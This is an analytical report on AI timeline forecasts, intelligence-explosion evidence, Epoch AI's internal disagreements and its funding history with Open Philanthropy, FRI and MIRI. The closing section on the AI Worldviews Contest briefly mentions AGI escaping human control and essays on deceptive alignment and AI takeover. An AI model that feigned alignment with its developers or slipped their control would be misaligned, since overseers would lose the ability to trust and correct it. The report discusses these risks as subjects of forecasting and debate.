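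Like other articles in the newsletter, Ho and Whitfill's represented their views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later article by Ho, carries a notice to that effect. Ho and Whitfill's article therefore fails the fifth test, that the organisation holds the view. It also fails the fourth, because it gives no forecast outside the funder's stated range.

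### The evidence in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson and Eth co-wrote, uses the Ho and Whitfill estimates to argue that an explosion is possible. It averages the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from one doubling every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

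Continuing the same sum gives infinite progress about two months later, so the formula can't describe progress near that point. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this and said their calculation assumes no other bottleneck. They also warned that the estimates of *r* may be too high, because they come from years when compute grew quickly. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have happened only because companies had more compute.

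Chan and colleagues called the evidence on compute mixed. They accepted that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but thought that nobody yet knew whether experiments do need more. Whitfill and Wu had reached a similar conclusion. As a coauthor, Davidson had therefore endorsed a version of the objection that Epoch researchers first raised, while still arguing that governments should prepare for an explosion.

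Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough. Their lead author works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the others include Whitfill, Wu and Phil Trammell, who is affiliated with Epoch. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate if the numbers of human researchers and chips stopped growing. For this to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

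*(software gain from more research effort) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better software) > 1*

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They set the elasticity of software efficiency with respect to research effort at 1, because both had been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated its elasticity with respect to software efficiency at 6.5. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the index.

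To estimate the actual rise, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from using AI for software engineering, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise.

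Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But the threshold is also uncertain, because they assumed that software efficiency triples each year. That estimate is based mainly on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency improves tenfold each year across the whole development process. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it.

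Research effort has probably been growing faster than they assumed, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% figure is probably also rising. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 chose better than human researchers half the time, and a 2026 model did so 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself but might do so soon. Chan and colleagues cited this result and agreed that current gains were too small.

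Cunningham and colleagues also found support for Epoch's 2024 warning about hardware. They cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only with more compute, automated researchers could invent better algorithms that nobody yet has enough chips to use, and capabilities would stall until the supply of chips caught up. But companies may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different ones.

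Theorists have begun to address Ho and Whitfill's complaint that the models count AI researchers without considering how capable they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both yielding more research from each unit of compute and reducing the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so those that AI can't do may hold back the rest. The paper leaves a full treatment of the various uses of compute in AI research to future work.

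The main evidence still missing would come from the experiments that Ho and Whitfill wanted. Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but recognised that this would be expensive. As an alternative, they suggested asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

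## Epoch AI researchers' case for timelines of decades

The shortest AI timelines usually depend on the software feedback loop, so someone who doubts the loop will probably expect a later date. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, argued for later dates in April 2025 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, the jobs people can do from home, and around a 30% chance of this happening within ten years.

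Erdil gave the loop about a 10% chance, meaning that at some point in the next decade algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's computing stock no more than doubled. Besides citing the compute bottleneck, he argued that real research is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He admitted that these arguments were not very strong and gave the loop about even odds if they failed, which implies roughly a 20% chance that they fail.

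### Nvidia's revenue as a clock

Erdil objected that short timelines are based on extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI has become. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Labour's share of the US economy is measurable, but extrapolating it would give a timeline of a century or more. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, and chose Nvidia's because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI.

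Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion. He cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But Erdil noted that since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding a steady $20 billion or so of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He thought this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling.

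His precedent was the internet. Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. It has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

Erdil wrote that the 30% figure affected the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would lead to timelines of decades. A simple calculation contradicts this. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by the same proportion after each one:

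| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years. The revenue threshold matters just as much, because the last doublings on the 30% path take the longest. If AI did the work for an eighth of what people are paid, revenue of $2.5 trillion would be enough. That is four doublings away instead of seven, and those four would take about seven years on the 30% path.

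### Revenue since the essay

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Annualised revenue rose by nearly $200 billion in a year, about two and a half times the steady pace Erdil had described. If revenue kept growing at 106% a year, it would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032, about the date he got by assuming no slowdown, which he had called unrealistic.

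AI companies' revenue has also beaten Erdil's expectations. In March 2025 he and Barnett, two Epoch researchers, recorded a podcast about their timelines, in which Erdil called his pessimism about revenue his most informative mistake. In late 2023 he had guessed that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By the end of July 2026, less than three years later, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

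These results weaken the slowdown premise but do not refute it. Internet revenue doubled about ten times before it slowed, so a year or two of fast growth could not have shown when that boom would end. Nvidia's sales also measure what companies spend on chips, which can exceed what customers will pay for AI. But Erdil argued for adding a decade or more to the simple extrapolation partly on the grounds that growth rates were already falling, and Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over the latest year.

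### Chips compared with brains

Erdil also estimated a date by comparing the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. He expected AI to need, at first, at least as much computation as the people whose remote work it takes over. For one brain he used Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to only four million brains.

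He then estimated that in 20 years, if chip prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide 10²⁶ FLOP per second, around ten times the computation of all human brains combined. He considered this a good default for the point at which AI work overtakes human work in importance.

It is easy to argue for an earlier date than this estimate. By Erdil's own reasoning, AI has to match only remote workers, who are far fewer than the whole population. Even matching everyone would cost about $1 trillion a year at those prices.

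The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the $20 trillion threshold. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, a year of one brain's computation costs about $100. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, automating remote work would cost a tiny fraction of the wages it replaced, and Nvidia's revenue would not need to approach $20 trillion. The two arguments are consistent only if AI uses far more computation than people do for the same work.

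Erdil thought that AI would start out inefficient. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at long research tasks like those OpenAI's Deep Research performs. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work. He also estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip, which is roughly the world's output per person. He said this revenue per chip had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, although the models had become much more capable.

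### The disagreement inside Epoch

Epoch released the podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* on 28 March 2025 (Grilo, 2025). In it, Matthew Barnett, co-author of the Direct Approach paper, told Erdil that Erdil's timelines were the most conservative at Epoch and that his own were plausibly the most aggressive. Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

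Barnett and Erdil agreed about how AI would change the economy. In what Barnett called a "standard Epochean view", most of the effect comes from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Both contrasted this with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Erdil pointed out that mathematicians make up a tiny part of the economy. Science may need mathematics, but automating mathematics alone would leave science's other bottlenecks in place.

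The disagreement was mainly about agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt when circumstances change. Erdil relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with skills people find easy, probably because evolution has had so long to refine them. He suggested that how much people differ in a skill is a clue to whether evolution optimised them for it. Taking a chess program from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion required about 100,000 times as much effective computation, which suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Nearly everyone can plan an ordinary day or assemble furniture, so these skills may be much harder to reproduce in machines.

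His examples came from the models of early 2025. One puzzle hid a password in one of a row of numbered files and told the model that whenever it opened an empty file, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random and incurred a penalty for each attempt. In another example, Claude took about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, even though it knew the walkthrough.

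Barnett replied that critics had been finding such failures for years and that models had soon overcome most of them. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating graduate students in about a year. He also offered a rough model in which AI masters one domain at a time: game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four domains remained, AI might master the last in 10 to 15 years.

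Erdil answered that training compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude while AI mastered those domains, and that nobody could repeat that growth in the next decade. He also expected more obstacles to appear, because people had often thought AI needed only one more ability and then discovered that it lacked others. This second argument is stronger against a particular date than against rapid progress, since it doesn't show how many obstacles are left.

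He said he would change his mind if he saw a fast, trustworthy trend on a test of agency, or if models learned to play unfamiliar games well. He said such evidence would sway him more than revenue would. His examples are now old, and at least one related skill has improved, since newer Claude models make better research decisions than those of 2025.

Barnett also asked why Erdil, who kept revising his forecasts towards earlier dates, didn't adopt a much earlier one. If the direction of the next revision is predictable, the current forecast is wrong. Erdil thought he had not revised often enough to show a bias. In 2023, he had forecast that AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away, and in the podcast he said about 30. Four weeks later, his essay gave 20 years for full automation of remote work.

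### Explosive growth, where the two organisations agree

Erdil expected the economy to change enormously once AI could do most work, a view close to Open Philanthropy's research. In 2021, Davidson wrote a report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% in a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which Open Philanthropy supported and Davidson commented on, uses the same threshold and examines three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it.

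Their main argument, which they credit partly to Davidson, begins with labour. An economy can build more machines by reinvesting what it produces, but it can't build more workers. If AI can replace workers, both become things that investment can multiply:

*Y = A × Kᵝ*

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. If technology stays the same, doubling *K* multiplies output by 2ᵝ. Doubling the resources that go into research also improves technology, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 doublings of *A* for the US economy. If β + 0.32 is greater than 1, meaning β is above 0.68, doubling both *K* and research resources more than doubles output. The economy can reinvest some of that output, and growth accelerates. Economists often assume that β is 1, because a second copy of every factory and worker should produce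 as much as the first.

The next argument doesn't depend on better technology. At 2023 chip prices, running as much computation as a human brain cost about $15,000 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if AI workers were that cheap and as productive as average US workers, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by building more of them. With an estimate of the brain's computation ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

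In their third argument, they allow for some work that AI never does. If people kept 10% of tasks, AI could do unlimited amounts of everything else, and the tasks depended on one another fairly strongly (a ρ of −1 in the formula for research effort and compute), moving everyone to the remaining tasks would still raise output 100-fold. That takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. Growth would therefore be explosive if the change took a decade, but would stay below 30% a year if the change were spread steadily over several decades.

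The objections Erdil and Besiroglu took most seriously were regulation, slow automation, scarce resources and unreliable AI, but they thought each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. To show how hard it is to contain a valuable technology, they described how England banned the export of industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s.

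Epoch AI's researchers concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% was unreasonable. By their account, Davidson, the funder's researcher, had tentatively put the probability at 30%, somewhat lower than their own estimate. Both estimates assumed that such AI would arrive, so neither was a forecast of when.

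### GATE and its 23% growth

In March 2025 Epoch released GATE, a model that combines AI development with the growth of the whole economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), is credited to Epoch. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a growing share of tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more AI. This loop resembles Davidson's, but GATE does not represent competing companies. Instead, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch based the link between compute and automation partly on Cotra's 2020 report.

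According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the model consistently produces enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with cautious assumptions about research. Epoch assumed that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. In the model, the economy grows 2 to 20 times faster during automation than its recent average of about 3% a year.

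With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the two hosts of an economics podcast recalled nearly falling off their chairs at that number. Epoch's own researchers, Potlogea and Ho (2025), called it extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They also reported that the model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 50 times the size of OpenAI's Stargate project. The planner invests this much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, which makes reaching full automation sooner very valuable.

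Potlogea and Ho tried to make the GATE model more realistic by adding investors who doubt that full automation is possible, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find new tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. They concluded that it is a mistake to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. Since GATE leaves out many real obstacles, such as scarce data and the need for robots, its results are better evidence against confidently ruling out explosive growth than for any particular growth rate.

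GATE differs from Davidson's work on the software-only singularity. In GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year, so a software explosion confined to AI companies cannot occur. Erdil's essay also puts broad automation before rapid growth. His dates are much later than GATE's, though Grilo identifies him as the GATE paper's first author. One week after Epoch announced the model, Erdil told Barnett that he expected growth to reach 5% in about 35 years.

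### Whether Epoch contradicted Open Philanthropy

Erdil published his essay in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter that he had led and mainly written since its launch in December 2024. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) described the newsletter's contents as less formal than full papers. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, the posts "reflect the views of their authors" and Epoch does not necessarily endorse them, unlike its formal reports and papers. Erdil wrote that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines than his. He left Epoch soon afterward to co-found Mechanize with Besiroglu.

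The forecast in the essay was also close to the funder's published ones. Cotra's median was 2050 in her 2020 forecast, for a similar level of AI, and 2040 in her 2022 forecast, for a less demanding level. Erdil's median of about 2045 falls between the two, and his 30% chance by 2035 is close to her 35% by 2036. Barnett expected the necessary capabilities in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, which was at least as early as Cotra's 2040.

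Erdil and Cotra disagreed more sharply in November 2023, when they and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, forecast when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. *AI Timelines* gives their medians as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. All three used the same definitions and date, so the 27-year gap between Cotra, one of Open Philanthropy's forecasters, and Erdil, a researcher at its grantee, reflects a real disagreement.

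Even so, the probabilities they gave for each year overlapped a great deal. Toby Ord, who reproduced them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), pointed out that all three forecasts peaked in the near future and had a long tail. Erdil's forecast has since moved earlier and Kokotajlo's later. In the podcast, Erdil put the chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030 at about 15%, even though his median was decades away.

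The claim that Epoch contradicted its funder is therefore accurate only as shorthand for what one of its researchers said. Epoch gave those views a platform, which is some evidence that it did not discourage dissent. But its formal papers, including the growth review and GATE, built on Cotra's and Davidson's ideas and reached conclusions at least as dramatic as theirs.

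## Grants and prizes after public disagreement

Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, worth $47.8 million in total. About four-fifths of this, $38.8 million, came after Epoch released its Direct Approach model in May 2023, by which time its researchers had begun publishing forecasts that differed from Cotra's and Davidson's. FRI also received a prize and a larger grant after it published results that Coefficient Giving called a challenge to its own views, but MIRI's funding from Coefficient Giving stopped.

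### Epoch's grants beside its publications

| Date | Grant to Epoch | What Epoch or its researchers published |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000, general support | |
| February 2023 | $188,558, worldview investigations | |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565, general support | |
| May 2023 | | Direct Approach model, with a median of 2036 |
| November 2023 | | Erdil's median of 40 years for automating remote jobs, against Cotra's 13 |
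| 2024 | | Estimates of the returns to software research |
| April 2024 (Epoch's date) or February 2025 (the funder's) | $4,132,488, general support | |
| March 2025 | $70,000, FrontierMath improvements | GATE, and the podcast in which Erdil and Barnett disagreed |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000, general support | Erdil's case for timelines of decades |
| Later in 2025 | | Ho and Whitfill's doubts about the evidence on automated research |
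| March 2026 | $2,740,000, public tracker of data centres | |
| July 2026 | $600,000, computing budget | |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096, general support | |

The funder has published the same amounts as Epoch for the first five grants, but it dates one of them differently. Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025 and a term of two years. The later date is hard to reconcile with Epoch's accounts. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from all donors and clients in 2025, but the three grants that would then fall in that year total $12.7 million.

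Epoch may have recorded the grant when Open Philanthropy promised it in 2024, ten months before the formal award. Epoch also left its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had received and managed its money, in early 2025, so Open Philanthropy may have had to award the grant again to the new organisation. If Open Philanthropy's date is right, the grant followed Epoch's 2024 estimates of the returns to software research, but if Epoch's date is right, Open Philanthropy may have decided on the grant before it could have read them.

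Open Philanthropy's large grant to Epoch in April 2023 is little evidence of how the funder treats dissent, because it came a month before the Direct Approach forecast. Epoch's best-known work at the time was its data on the growth of training compute. Two months before the grant, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine people working full time, and had received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. It was trying to raise $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023, and the grant exceeded that target by about $850,000.

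### Why the funder renewed

Open Philanthropy gave a one-sentence explanation for its 2023 grant to Epoch, writing that Epoch studies trends in machine learning to understand the pace of AI progress and help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. It used nearly the same sentence for the $4.1 million grant. Neither explanation mentions whether Epoch's forecasts had been accurate or whether the funder agreed with them.

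Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch in its 2025 reader survey that the funder's AI grantmaking strategy depends heavily on AI timelines. He said his colleagues were updating their timelines analysis, often with values from Epoch's reports. Epoch chose to print this testimonial in its annual report, so it is bound to be favourable, but it shows that the funder was using Epoch's numbers to build its next forecast.

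A funder has a good reason to keep paying a grantee whose numbers contradict its own. Epoch's data showed, for example, that Cotra had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Anyone revising her forecast would want that correction and further measurements from Epoch.

Most of what Epoch produces is also not a forecast. In 2025 it published 38 short data analyses, 14 reports and papers, four new interactive databases and 40 issues of its newsletter. Two of the three grants in 2026 were for specific work, a public tracker of data centres and computing power. Coefficient Giving could have valued this work and thought little of Erdil's essay. The renewals therefore show that contradicting the funder did not outweigh Epoch's usefulness, but not whether it counted against Epoch at all, since nobody knows how much Epoch would have received if it had agreed with its funder more.

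### How much of Epoch's money this is

Epoch names donors who have given $70,000 or more. Apart from Coefficient Giving, the amounts it discloses add up to about $2.2 million:

| Donor | Total | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | May and October 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | January 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 |
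| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | September 2024 and September 2025 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | March 2023 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | December 2025 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving has provided about 96% of Epoch's large donations. This overstates its share of Epoch's income because it leaves out smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences donation of undisclosed size, and payments from clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater.

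Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025. The two grants from the funder that Epoch dates to that year total $8.57 million, or 83% of that amount. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, and the other donations it lists for the year would have covered a little over three months of that spending.

Epoch took on 13 commissioned projects in 2025, and its clients could replace some of this money, but it still depends heavily on one donor. In January 2026 it was trying to raise $3 million for a more ambitious plan and thought it could use another $10 million well. The October grant from Coefficient Giving was far larger than both sums combined and more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Epoch does not state how many years the grant covers.

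Other donors seem to have had similar reasons for giving. One who gave a token amount through Manifund, a platform that lets selected people distribute grants, thought Epoch was far better than anyone else at explaining what was happening in AI. The donor was less sure how well Epoch's work reached decision-makers, and worried that it might draw more people into the race to build advanced AI or put more pressure on those who learned they were losing, but thought that on balance Epoch was doing great work. The donor's explanation did not mention Epoch's disagreements with its main funder.

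Epoch also has ties to its funder's forecasters beyond the grants. Its 2024 tax return, as reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, lists Besiroglu as president and Davidson as vice president, both unpaid. By January 2026 its board consisted of Davidson, Cotra, Sevilla and Maria de la Lama. Davidson and Cotra, whose forecasts Epoch's researchers disputed most, therefore help oversee Epoch. This makes it harder to see Epoch as an outside critic that the funder merely tolerates.

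### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced that they had left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do whole jobs, and eventually aimed to automate the entire economy. Barnett described the company as a bet on the view of broad automation that he and Erdil had set out on Epoch's podcast a few weeks earlier. Sevilla later wrote that three other employees had left with Besiroglu, so apparently one person besides Erdil and Barnett went too.

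People concerned about AI safety mainly complained that money meant to reduce the risks of AI had paid for the early careers of people who were now trying to speed it up. Epoch had also shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics took as an endorsement. Others asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for anything developed there.

One critic suggested that Epoch might owe its donors any unspent money if its outlook on AI risk had changed since early 2023, when it was raising funds to last until September 2025. In that case, donors might have been supporting an organisation they would no longer have chosen. The critic did not claim that this had happened, but said someone should check.

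Defenders answered that Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts and had received them. The founders had also been open about their doubts, and Barnett had argued publicly against common views on AI risk, so a funder who cared what Epoch's staff believed could have asked. This seems a fair reply in Open Philanthropy's case, because it gave most of its money as general support, which leaves the recipient free to choose its projects, and published no condition about the staff's views.

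Sevilla then made the dispute worse by explaining his own position. He wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster AI development. He wanted his older relatives to benefit from AI while they were alive. He would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He said he would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk a hundredfold, but he did not think the world faced such a choice. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff held many others.

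In June, Epoch AI published Sevilla's more formal answer. He wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator and that staff with different beliefs about AI would naturally leave to pursue them. He said Epoch might negotiate a fairly priced deal with departing employees who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have commented publicly on the departures, so its later grants are the best evidence of how it reacted. The $8.5 million grant does not show its reaction, because Epoch dates it only to April 2025, the month of the announcement. Funders usually take weeks or months to decide on a grant of that size, so Open Philanthropy had probably decided before it heard about Mechanize.

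The 2026 grants are better evidence. They total $26.1 million, more than half of the funder's total giving to Epoch, and came at least 11 months after the announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's survival, also made both of its listed grants to Epoch in 2026. So at least two funders concerned about AI risk did not hold the Mechanize episode against Epoch for long.

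By then, however, many of the dissenters had left Epoch. Besiroglu and Barnett had written the paper behind the Direct Approach, Erdil had made the case for timelines of decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu had written the 2024 paper on software research with a third author. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch after they left. The funder may not have minded their conclusions, or it may have disliked them and found Epoch more attractive once they were gone.

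Sevilla's case is clearer, since he was still Epoch's director in 2026. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million after he had publicly favoured faster AI development, which most of the funder's AI safety grantees would reject. This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving tolerates disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but weaker evidence that it tolerates disagreement about timelines and takeoff speeds, which Sevilla's remarks barely addressed.

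### FRI's prize and later grants

FRI received its first large grants before it published anything that challenged the funder. According to *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Open Philanthropy did not pay specifically for the 2022 tournament. In December 2022, after the tournament had ended, it recommended two grants to FRI worth $6.3 million over three years for future research. FRI published the tournament results in 2023.

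Open Philanthropy then gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the write-up. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge" to the funder's views on AI. The prize was about 1% of what FRI had already received from Open Philanthropy, so it mattered more as a public statement than as money. It showed other grantees that the funder would praise work whose findings differed from the funder's own forecasts.

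Two years later, Open Philanthropy gave FRI a further $10.08 million in general support, 60% more than the two 2022 grants combined. The earlier grants were due to run out at the end of 2025, so this looks like an ordinary renewal. Still, Open Philanthropy renewed the funding after the tournament's forecasters had given much lower probabilities of transformative AI than Cotra, and after it was clear that they had underestimated AI progress.

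Because FRI published other people's forecasts, it had less reason than Epoch to fear losing funding over them. Open Philanthropy could pay FRI to run good tournaments without taking a position on the forecasters' conclusions.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

The FRI prize was a late addition to a contest that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2023. Open Philanthropy described the contest as the successor to a much larger competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that shut down after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage people who had already begun essays for the earlier competition to publish them.

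Entrants could answer either of two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI arrives by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

In the contest, AGI meant AI that developers could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Open Philanthropy's grantees could enter, but its employees and their immediate families could not.

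Judges screened the entries for good faith without knowing who had written them, then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners. Two-thirds of the score depended on how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs about the probability or danger of AGI, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts involved. An essay that agreed with the judges for reasons they already knew would have scored badly on the first criterion.

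Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's views, but it published the range of the judges' opinions. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their probabilities of catastrophe, if AGI came by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The panel included staff who worked on global health and staff who worked on AI.

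These figures show how much the funder's staff disagreed with one another. Cotra had published a median of 2040 the previous year, and Davidson's takeoff report had a median of 2043, so both gave AGI or something like it at least an even chance by 2043. No judge on the panel put the chance above about 45%. Cotra's definition was less demanding than the contest's, which accounts for part of the gap, but Davidson's was stricter. Open Philanthropy still described its published work, including Cotra's and Davidson's, as broadly representing the panel's views.

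The contest drew 135 entries and paid out $225,000:

| Prize | Essay | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Quintin Pope |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | David Wheaton |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Zach Freitas-Groff |
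| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Michael Cohen |
| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Alex Bates |

At least four of the six argued for a less alarming view than the one common among AI safety researchers. Halperin and his coauthors argued that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Pope argued against the idea, known as the sharp left turn, that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its training to share human values. Wheaton thought AI systems were very unlikely to pretend to share their developers' goals during training, and Cohen thought AI trained to imitate people would probably pose no threat to humanity's survival. Only the essay on financial markets was mainly about timelines.

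The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. They added that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Schukraft asked researchers not to treat the list of winners as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. He did not report how far the essays had moved any judge's probabilities, though this was the contest's main criterion.

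The contest shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for criticism, but it is a much easier test than the Epoch or MIRI cases. The contest invited the entries and rewarded entrants for changing the judges' minds, so they did not face the risk an organisation takes when it contradicts its funder unasked in the middle of a grant.

### The end of MIRI's funding

MIRI's support from Open Philanthropy grew quickly and then stopped. The funder made five grants to it:

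| Date | Amount | Term or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for programmers moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |

The last grant, $7.7 million in total, included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had begun giving through Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* therefore lists only the remaining $6.24 million. MIRI (2020) announced the full grant as its largest ever. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it would provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

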